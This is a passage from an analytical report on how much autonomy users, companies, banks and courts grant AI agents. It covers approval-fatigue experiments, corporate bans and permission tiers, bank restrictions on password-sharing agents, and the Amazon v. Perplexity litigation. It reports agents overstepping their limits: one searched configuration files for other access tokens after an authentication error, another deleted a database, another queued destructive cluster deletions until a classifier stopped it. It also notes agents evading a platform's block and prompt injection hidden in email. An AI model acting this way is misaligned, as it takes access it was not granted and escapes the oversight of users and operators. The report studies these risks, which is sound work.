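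Coders who choose to use agents are also an unusual group. InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026) ("84% of Britons are not ready to give AI agents significant control") reports a British poll of 2,000 adults in which 34% would give agents no control over their lives and another 27% preferred an agent that prepares actions and waits for approval. People often behave less cautiously than they say they will, but the telemetry still leaves out most of the population.

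Institutions are also largely absent from the evidence. The API data include companies' agents but show single actions without the decisions that led to them. When Anthropic let outside researchers study conversations from April and May 2026, including about 250,000 from Claude Code, it excluded all Team, Enterprise and API customers.

### Why people approve what they should refuse

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who must approve many requests to stop paying close attention to them. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. This does not prove that they are fatigued, because most commands are harmless and even a fully attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which is more suggestive. They evidently do refuse when a question seems worth reading,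 although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people catch dangerous commands. The testers worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

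The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been hastier to begin with. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers guarding their own files may do better. But about five in six testers approved the command even at the start of a session, so fatigue within the session can explain only part of the failure.

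People do much better when they expect danger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, and players missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands, though 7% of players did not try and approved everything. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, whereas a developer at work may go weeks without seeing one. The players were volunteers and the commands were different, so two-thirds and 13.6% are only roughly comparable. But the gap suggests that many people can recognize a dangerous command and mostly fail to look for one.

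The August 2026 experiment on user-written permission policies tested everyday tasks instead of coding. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports on 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven overreached. The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

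- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people decided only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them, which included all seven overreaching ones.
- 35 people wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The group with the AI reviewer approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% for people who decided every action and 67% for people who were asked to decide under rules they had written. The participants who wrote rules had chosen "ask" in 114 of 140 cases, so they had mostly postponed their decisions. Their 67% covers only actions they had asked to see, so the comparison with the other groups is imperfect.

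These averages include one action that few people would call reckless, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which between 84% and 100% of each group approved. Without that call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%. The other six actions included posting publicly that the user was traveling, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading private messages. People without special training refused most of these more troubling requests under two of the three arrangements, but they still approved a substantial share. No real money or data was at stake, and the exercise took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to tire.

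Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners about their own habits. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half of those (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. But 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never let it run commands with full administrative control of the machine.

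The volunteers probably had stronger opinions about permissions than most developers, and people tend to overstate their own diligence. The hired testers' results give some reason to doubt that half of all developers read every prompt carefully. The study is better evidence that the same person's caution varies. Of the respondents, 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects, and 76.6% check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. One interviewee said a deadline three hours away was enough to make them stop reading anything.

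Another interviewee became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. A vivid case can therefore change the behavior that commentators cite it to predict. The number of people who react this way is unknown, and a different interviewee who worried about permissions at first stopped caring as the same requests kept coming.

The results also suggest that removing human approval is not necessarily reckless. In auto mode, Claude Code sends each potentially risky action to an automated classifier that can block it. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to the testers. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions are not typical, so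 the mode may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But a person who replaces their own inattentive approvals with a decent automated check may allow the agent more autonomy while making an accident less likely.

### What a single case can establish

Defenders of the argument from recklessness can accept all of this and still reply that one clear case refutes the claim that nobody will over-delegate, even if telemetry shows that most users are careful. This matters for any safety plan that depends on every user being careful. If one reckless deployment were enough to cause a catastrophe, the good sense of all the other users would not prevent it.

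The reply is correct, but the objection about institutions does not depend on the universal claim. Someone who relies on banks, employers and regulators to limit agents already expects some users to be reckless. They assume that a reckless user will not control a power grid, or that somebody else could stop the agent if one did. A case in which a user loses their own files does not test that assumption.

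More importantly, one case can reveal how caution can fail, and the same failure may then occur wherever the same conditions exist. A single well-studied poisoning can likewise show that a chemical is toxic without showing how many people have swallowed it. Approval fatigue seems to require many requests, few of them dangerous, and a person with other things to do. These conditions aren't unique to private individuals, and people whose job is to review an agent's work may face all of them. Thirteen of the 18 practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed worked for companies with more than 500 employees.

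Professional expertise does not necessarily protect against related habits. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomized trial in which 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, analyzed data with a coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The practitioners went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because both options were defensible, following the agent was not in itself a mistake. But if experts let an agent settle such questions for them, an institution that appoints an expert to supervise it may get less independent judgment than it expects.

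The appeal to mechanisms is therefore a good argument, though the vivid cases are not its best evidence. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that approval fatigue caused the famous accidents. Yue's agent skipped the confirmation she had asked for, and Crane's agent never requested one. Researchers learned about approval fatigue from experiments and usage data, which would be just as persuasive if the accidents had never happened.

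The PocketOS case did show that an agent blocked by a credential problem may look for another credential and use it. The examples Anthropic adapted from its internal log include an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking anyone. Someone who inferred from PocketOS that the same thing could happen at a large AI company would have been right.

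The observer could not have inferred how Anthropic would respond to the incidents in its log. The company used them to design the classifier behind auto mode, now the default for its own staff. In one internal session, an agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and it presumably selected a success. Even so, the agent behaved at least as alarmingly as in the famous cases, and the outcome was different because the company had not left the decision to the agent or to a tired employee.

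## How do organizations decide what their agents may do?

In early 2026, individuals and companies had to decide about OpenClaw at the same time, so their decisions can be compared directly. OpenClaw is the open-source agent that later deleted Summer Yue's emails. The Korean business outlet Bizhankook reported that its developer, Peter Steinberger, said it attracted two million visitors within a week of its release.

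Some companies banned OpenClaw before anything had gone wrong. On January 26, Jason Grad, chief executive of the internet proxy company Massive, told his 20 employees to keep it off company hardware and work-linked accounts. None of them had installed it yet. Three days later, an employee of the software company Valere mentioned it on an internal channel for new technology, and the company's president quickly replied that it was strictly banned. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, which reprints part of a Wired report, describes both cases. In Korea, the internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun restricted OpenClaw in early February. Kakao said its rule covered the internal network and work devices and was meant to protect the company's information, according to Seo (2026) in *AI Freely Controls Computers*.

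One unnamed Meta executive said that he had told his own team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs, which is narrower than the "Meta ban" headlines suggest. It is not known whether the order applied to Yue, who also worked at Meta, but a rule about work laptops would not have protected her private inbox, because it would not have restricted what employees ran at home.

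In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the country's largest banks, told staff not to install OpenClaw on office computers. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) attributes this to people who asked not to be named.

Other companies tested the agent where it could do little damage. A week after its ban, Valere let its research team run OpenClaw on an old computer. The team recommended limiting who could give it orders and protecting its control panel with a password, but warned that users must accept that the agent can be tricked, for example by instructions hidden in an email. Valere's chief executive, Guy Pistone, gave a team 60 days to make OpenClaw safe and said the company would give it up if they failed. Attack of the Fanboy reports that an executive at Durbink bought a separate machine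 to test the agent, disconnected from company systems. Massive, which had also banned OpenClaw at first, tested it on isolated cloud machines and then released a product that lets OpenClaw agents use its web services.

These companies were clearly more cautious than OpenClaw's enthusiasts. But bans make news too, and these stories leave out companies that quietly allowed the agent. The bans were mostly about data leaks, so they do not show how much freedom the same companies would give an agent they considered secure.

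There is better evidence from OpenClaw's own side that the caution was widespread. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) wrote in late September that IT departments in most organizations still banned such platforms by default, though Lin gives no figures and was announcing a version designed to overcome their objections. OpenAI was an exception. According to the same post, it was already running OpenClaw agents with full access to codebases. One of its employees describes an agent that traces a fault, writes a fix and merges it into the company's code.

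### From the first request to withdrawal

A company that does not ban an agent still has to decide what the agent may do. Suppose a retailer wants an agent to issue refunds. The steps below combine recommendations from published frameworks with examples from companies. A small firm may skip several of these steps.

The security team first decides whether the agent may run on company systems. It has good reason to refuse, because it will be blamed for a leak while the savings go to another department. Pistone said OpenClaw could reach Valere's cloud services and its clients' credit card information from one developer's machine.

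Whoever runs the refund system then decides what the agent can access. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) propose five levels of access for regulated settings. At the lowest, the agent works only with text that someone gives it. The next three levels add safe local tools, read-only access to outside sources, and the ability to create drafts that are easy to undo. At the highest, the agent can make payments or change official records. They argue that the more an agent can access, the less it should do unsupervised, because nobody is there to correct an unsupervised agent. An agent that reads new laws and posts summaries can therefore run alone, but one that files contracts should not. The refund system's owner can refuse to let the agent change records, and will have to explain any missing money.

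Limits on access can also make an agent less capable. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about their use of AI in software engineering. Some companies could not let confidential data leave their premises, so they used smaller local models that were less capable than large cloud-hosted ones.

The next step is a trial in which the agent drafts refunds and an employee issues them. Staff can reject its drafts, but may lose time correcting them. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes an eight-day pilot with test users, in which an agent diagnosed problems in a recommendation system and proposed changes to an operator. The developers kept the decision with the operator because some of the agent's diagnoses made sense on their own but broke business rules it could not see. Operators also considered things that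 nobody had recorded, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze. A standard benchmark would probably not reveal either problem.

If the trial goes well, the retailer might let the agent issue refunds of up to $200 alone but require a supervisor's approval for larger ones. Safin and Balta call this kind of fixed stop a checkpoint. With escalation, the alternative, the agent decides when to ask. Escalation takes less of the supervisor's time, but it fails when the agent is confidently wrong. The supervisor can refuse any refund above the limit and is likely to be blamed for approving a bad one. Where mistakes can injure people, one reviewer may not be enough. One safety-regulated company in the study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues requires two people to evaluate code.

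The retailer may later consider raising the limit to $1,000. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements only when an agent has demonstrated its reliability. Reliability may not be enough, because *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an agent's allowed autonomy by how much accountability the organization is willing to assume. An executive can therefore refuse an excellent agent because nobody wants to answer for its mistakes. At the highest of its five levels, "mind off", the paper treats an agent's failure as a failure of governance, so the executive who approved the agent has the most to lose.

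Limits can also loosen for reasons unrelated to reliability. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that when staffing is tight, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents turn to a human. If a company passes fewer cases to its staff because they are busy, the agent is allowed to do more on its own even though it has not become more reliable.

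Finally, the company can withdraw permission. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that a firm with no basis for any claim about an agent's reliability must fix the problem, suspend the agent's work or document that it accepts a high risk. The last option lets the work continue, but somebody has to accept the risk on the record. A manager who withdraws an agent may lose the savings and have to find people to do the work, which is harder if the staff who used to issue refunds have left.

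### Why an organization may be more cautious than a user

A large organization encounters rare errors that a single user may never see. Suppose an agent makes a damaging mistake once in 10,000 tasks. Someone who gives it ten tasks a week has about a 5% chance of seeing such a mistake in a year, while a company that gives it 1,000 tasks a day should expect about 36. The company cannot easily ignore the risk, but frequent errors do not always make it more cautious. A large company can treat 36 modest losses as a routine expense, while a single loss might ruin a small company.

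Several reviewers also catch more bad deployments than one reviewer does. If three people must all approve a deployment, and each would approve a bad one 30% of the time, all three will approve it only 2.7% of the time, provided they judge independently. If two of them just trust the first, the figure is still 30%.

The same rule also blocks good deployments. If each of the three reviewers mistakenly refuses a good deployment 20% of the time, at least one of them will refuse it 49% of the time. An organization can therefore allow its agents to do less than their reliability warrants, even when no reviewer is especially timid.

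Liability to others is another reason for caution. A user who loses their own files has nobody to compensate, but Valere could have exposed its clients' data. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 75% of leaders at large enterprises named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents.

### Why it may be less cautious

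The people who decide whether to deploy an agent may gain from it while others bear the losses. Suppose an agent saves a company $300,000 a year but causes $500,000 of damage, of which $400,000 falls on customers who are never compensated. The company gains $200,000 after its share of the damage, but the company and its customers together lose $200,000. This is over-delegation even if every manager has calculated the company's interests correctly. The same can happen inside a company when one department keeps the savings and another handles the complaints.

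Responsibility may also be unclear. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators. Among regulators, 38% placed primary responsibility for AI on the regulated financial institution, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case. Parties that expect someone else to answer for a mistake have less reason to prevent it.

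But the same survey suggests that established institutions are worried. Among traditional financial institutions, 60% named the loss of human oversight as a risk, compared with 42% of regulators. These institutions have also been slower to adopt agents, with 45% piloting or using them, compared with 57% of younger financial technology firms. Caution may explain part of this difference, but older computer systems and poor data also slow them down.

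### Are the limits due to reluctance or unreliability?

The most detailed evidence about what deployed agents may do comes from 2025. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026, first published in December 2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and conducted 20 case studies between April and November 2025. The main results concern the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or a pilot.

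The best-known finding is that 68% of deployed agents run fewer than ten steps before a human intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. These figures come from the 60 systems whose builders answered the question. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through Berkeley events and professional networks. Even with a random sample of 60, the true value of the 68% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 80%.

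In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agent followed a structured workflow instead of planning freely. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks. It completes each step by itself but cannot change the order. Other teams gave agents read-only access, tested the agents' changes in isolation, or deployed agents to employees before customers.

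The number of steps an agent may take only roughly measures how much autonomy it is allowed. An agent can take 50 harmless steps to search a library, while the PocketOS agent deleted a database with a single request. The restrictions on what agents could change are therefore better evidence of caution than the 68% figure.

The survey shows that many organizations limited their agents. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they restricted autonomy to keep their systems reliable. When asked about their top priority in development, 38% of builders chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) interprets the limits as a sign that models were not yet reliable enough for long independent work. If that is right, the teams were allowing roughly what their agents could handle, and the finding is not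 evidence that they were unwilling to delegate work their agents could do. The limits should then loosen as agents improve.

Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may instead remain as a deliberate design principle. Their interviews cannot show whether this is true, because a team with an unreliable agent and a team reluctant to delegate may impose the same ten-step limit.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues offer another explanation, that companies often cannot check whether an agent's work is right. At four of the 12 companies they studied, agents showed capabilities in experiments that the companies did not use in production. One safety-regulated company had built a group of agents that broke down possible malfunctions, rated their severity and produced a table of requirements. A human still made the final evaluation. Safety work requires documenting the limits of the agents'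 behavior, but the company could not do this, and nobody could establish whether the agents were reliable enough.

The three explanations predict different responses to change:

| Reason for the limit | What would loosen it |
|---|---|
| The agent is unreliable | A more reliable agent |
| Its work is hard to check | A cheaper or better check, even with the same agent |
| People are reluctant | Neither, at least for some time |

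The clearest evidence of reluctance would be a limit that a company kept after getting good evidence that the agent did the task reliably and that its remaining errors were easy to fix. Researchers would have to follow the same deployment through several generations of models while the task stayed the same. They would also have to ask whether anyone had reconsidered the limit, since an old setting may remain because nobody has looked at it.

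Rising accuracy would not be enough for this test. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could make an agent look reliable even if it causes a catastrophe 1% of the time. If a company keeps its limits because the agent's worst failures are as bad as ever, it is responding to the agent's reliability, not simply being reluctant.

One of Pan's case studies fits the explanation about checking. The only agent that could explore without a fixed workflow worked in an isolated environment where automated tests checked its changes. A single case is weak evidence, but neither of the other two explanations alone predicts that the agent with the most freedom would be one whose work a computer could check.

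Evidence from 2026 shows that companies are using agents more while keeping many controls. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* cites a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents said their organizations were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software vendor Dynatrace, which found that humans verify 69% of agents' decisions and that about half of large enterprises' agent projects are still pilots or proofs of concept. In the interviews by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues, every company that gave agents bounded tasks of their own required human verification at a minimum.

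Other figures suggest that agents have much more freedom. CIO Dive reports a June 2026 Cloud Security Alliance finding that 62% of financial firms have deployed agents and 93% of those give them autonomy. This need not contradict the Dynatrace figure, because a bank that lets one agent sort emails alone gives an agent autonomy even if its staff verify every loan decision. None of these surveys tracks the same agents as they become more reliable, so they cannot show whether organizations are reluctant to give agents more freedom.

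### What large companies disclose

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including all of the top 100, for acknowledgements of 24 risks from AI. A language model coded the passages, and people checked the results. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none.

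Companies were especially unlikely to acknowledge risks closely related to delegation. Only four of the top 100 companies acknowledged the loss of human agency, which includes delegating key decisions to AI, and two acknowledged that AI systems might act against human goals. Yet 96 of the 100 use AI in their operations, products or services. The researchers collected the documents in early 2026, so some companies may have said more since.

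Companies that don't publicly describe limits on their agents may still have them, because public documents rarely cover the controls that engineers use every day, such as read-only access or a required reviewer. Massive banned OpenClaw in a message to 20 people, and a much larger company could issue a similar ban without mentioning it in its annual report. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate how much companies do to manage risks.

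Reporting a precaution does not show that a company is careful. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported at least one measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it addressed. Only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three reported a precaution without acknowledging a risk. Saeri and colleagues cite research on environmental and social reporting, which found that some companies disclose strategically instead of changing what they do.

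Policy and practice can also diverge without any intent to mislead. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed firms, vendors and regulators, and all three groups place high importance on human oversight. Its report also warns that AI now produces so much code, so quickly, that manual review in financial firms is becoming less effective. A company could keep requiring human review of every change while its reviewers catch fewer and fewer problems.

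Employees may not know what their agents are allowed to do. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a November case study of one software organization, reports what ten people said about human control over agents' actions. One said agents acted without supervision, three said actions needed approval, two said agents took no actions, and four were unsure.

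## What happens when a user is willing and the other side is not?

An employer can restrict its own agents, but banks and shops also have to deal with agents that their customers have chosen. The bank customers who gave agents their passwords in the autumn of 2026 had already accepted the risk, so whether the agents could act depended on the banks. This makes the episode close to a direct test of how much a user's willingness alone allows an agent to do. The test is imperfect because nobody has published how many agents tried to log in or how many succeeded.

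### What the banks did

Press reports name six institutions, with different evidence for each.

| Institution | Reported action | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Refuses outside agents in general | Its chief executive, in public |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorized agents | Its chief executive, in public |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking third-party agents from its platforms | Unnamed sources |
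| Bank of America and Citi | Restrict third-party agents | Press reports |
| Wells Fargo | Is trying to contain the risks, with no specific block reported | Press reports |

JPMorgan's position is the clearest. *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, explained it on October 13 while discussing quarterly results. Dunya News quotes him as saying that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent" because that was "just too risky" for clients and for JPMorgan. His wording leaves room for agents the bank approves, and he said the bank was developing tools to manage the risk.

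Mills cites unnamed people who said that some agents had contacted call centers or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. This is the most alarming claim and has the weakest support. No named bank confirmed it, and the article describes no customer who lost money. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms. Dunya News repeated the claim a day later but credited Axios and did not confirm it independently. A bank could also mistake a customer's unusual request for an agent acting alone.

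### What a password gives away

An agent that logs in with a customer's password can do almost anything the customer can do online. The customer may only want it to check a balance, but a password cannot be limited to that. If the bank notices that software is operating the account, it can block the session. Banks are also rewriting their terms of service.

The alternative is an approved connection, in which the customer logs in with the bank directly and authorizes an app, which receives its own credential instead of the password. The bank can limit that credential to read-only access and cancel it at any time. Budgeting apps such as Quicken already have this kind of access, and Mills reported that most banks have authorized it for agents or are moving toward doing so. An agent with read-only access could warn a customer about an overdraft but not move money to prevent it.

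Cautious customers need the bank's cooperation as much as reckless ones do, because without an approved connection their only choices are to give an agent full control of the account or no access at all.

### Why would a bank refuse?

Security is a good reason for a bank to refuse a customer's agent, even if the agent is perfectly reliable. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart, and to know whether a customer had authorized an agent or the agent had got into the account some other way. If banks grew used to software logging in with customers' passwords, thieves using stolen passwords would also be harder to spot.

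Liability is harder to assess. A person in the industry told Dunya News that a transaction cannot count as unauthorized if the customer shared the credentials. If that is right, the customer may have to bear the loss, and the bank faces less risk. But a customer who asked an agent to pay one bill and lost their savings would surely dispute the loss, and the bank would have to deal with the dispute whoever won.

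Banks also have a commercial interest in keeping customers on their own websites and apps. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said the firm blocks agents because it wants "control over authentication and the experience". Authentication is a security concern, but control over the experience also lets a firm decide which products its customers see. The lenders' worry that agents will move customers' idle money is also partly commercial.

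It is hard to tell these motives apart by looking at what banks allow. Read-only access stops an agent from emptying an account, but it also stops the agent from moving deposits to a competitor. If a bank let a partner's agent make payments but refused a rival's equally secure agent, commercial interest would be the likelier explanation.

The motive for restricting agents affects how long the restrictions will last. A reliable way to identify agents would reduce the security problem, and a clear rule about who pays for losses would reduce the liability problem. A bank worried about its deposits might lift its restrictions in return for a fee, or because customers were leaving anyway. Any of these changes could give agents more freedom without making them more reliable.

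### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A similar conflict between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has gone to court. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that about a year before suing, Amazon had asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents, and that Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the case, says that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released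 an update to evade it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). The suit relied mostly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law.

In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and required the company to destroy data it had obtained that way (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). Rijo (2026) wrote in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the order had kept Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts, but the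 order seems never to have taken effect. The judge delayed it for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the appeals court to intervene, and that court then put it on hold (Bloomberg, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

On August 4, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit canceled the injunction. Its reasoning was roughly as follows:

1. The federal law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization.
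2. "Whoever" means a person (which includes a company), and Comet's assistant is a tool.
3. Comet runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.
4. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon's computers, so Amazon is unlikely to show that Perplexity broke this law.

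The third step matters most. At the June hearing, Eric Tung, one of the judges, had suggested a different analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters Amazon's computers. Stockopedia quotes him as saying that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy". The court settled the question by looking at which machines communicated with each other. A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts a shop directly, even if it did the same shopping for the same willing customer.

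The court was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an AI browser. But the judges kept the decision narrow, writing that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

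The case then continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by its own servers' activity. The August ruling depended on those servers never contacting Amazon's directly, so evidence that they had could reopen the question of who accessed the store.

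### Does the user's permission suffice?

A user's permission does not oblige a platform to accept an agent. The Ninth Circuit decided who was accessing Amazon's computers, not whether Amazon had to allow the access. In a footnote, the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

The ruling may increase the user's legal risk, because if the user is the one accessing the store, the user may also be the one breaking its terms. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He sees problems either way, since Amazon had clearly said it did not want these agents, but people could get into legal trouble by accident if every website's restrictions were enforceable.

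Two earlier cases show that a user's consent or a win under hacking law may settle little. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable under the same federal law for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had given it permission. The court in the Perplexity case distinguished that decision because the Ninth Circuit had assumed, with little analysis, that Power Ventures itself was accessing Facebook's computers.

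The other case involved hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn. It won in the Ninth Circuit on hacking law, but Ropes & Gray note that a district court later found it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

A user can waive their own objections to an agent reading their order history or spending their money, but not Amazon's, because Amazon owns the computers and set the terms of the user's account. A bank customer is in the same position.

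Amazon can also block an agent without waiting for a court. In September, it began blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see people's passwords or payment details, Constantin reported.

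Amazon's motives are as mixed as the banks'. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. According to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026), Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. Perplexity has an obvious interest in saying so, but Amazon's own objection that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages gives the argument some support. SiliconANGLE suggested that tens of billions of dollars in advertising could be at stake, since ads are of little use if no person is looking at the products.

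### How well can a refusal hold?

The banks' restrictions show that agents can have little autonomy even when individuals are willing to give them a lot. Researchers who asked only customers who share their passwords would probably expect agents to handle much more banking than the banks allow. However, Schwab's low count of blocked agents suggests that such customers may be few.

The Amazon case is a warning against relying on refusals alone. If the complaint is accurate, Amazon's technical barrier held for less than a day. The injunction didn't keep the agent out either, because it was on hold until the appeals court canceled it. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, points out that the ruling gives developers an incentive to build agents that work through users' own browsers and devices. Such agents may be harder to distinguish from their users.

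A bank's ban on agents can reduce their number but leave the undetected ones more dangerous, because they have more power than an approved connection would give them. Suppose 10,000 customers give agents their passwords and the bank detects 90% of the agents. The other 1,000 can still do nearly everything their users can. If the bank offered read-only access, some of those customers might accept it and stop sharing their passwords.

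Competition also makes it harder for banks to refuse agents, because customers can move to a bank with looser rules. Several executives told Mills that customers will want to use agents and that banks need to find a middle ground. A strict bank that was losing deposits would have a strong reason to find that middle ground quickly. Even so, a bank can welcome agents and still allow them little autonomy, as Scalable Capital does.

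A platform may also admit some agents and refuse others. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had blocked more of OpenAI's web crawlers, including the one ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. Amazon and OpenAI have since become partners. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* speculates that OpenAI's checkout feature could become an Amazon buy button. If that happened, a shopper's choice of agent would depend partly on which companies had made a deal with Amazon.

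The law can also take some of the decision away from the bank. In the United States, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, gives customers a right to electronic information about their accounts. Banks have challenged the rule that would implement it. Because the section covers information and not the power to move money, it supports read-only access more strongly than it supports agents that make payments.

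European law goes further. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires banks to let other firms read payment accounts and initiate payments when the customer consents. A bank cannot refuse just to keep the customer to itself. But the other firm needs authorization from a regulator, and the customer usually has to confirm each payment.

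## Do insurers and courts restrain the use of agents?

Courts and insurers seldom stop an agent's action as it happens, but they can influence how much freedom a company gives an agent, because a company that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. Insurers' influence depends on liability, since a company that never had to compensate anyone would have little reason to insure itself against other people's claims.

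### Who answers for an agent's mistakes?

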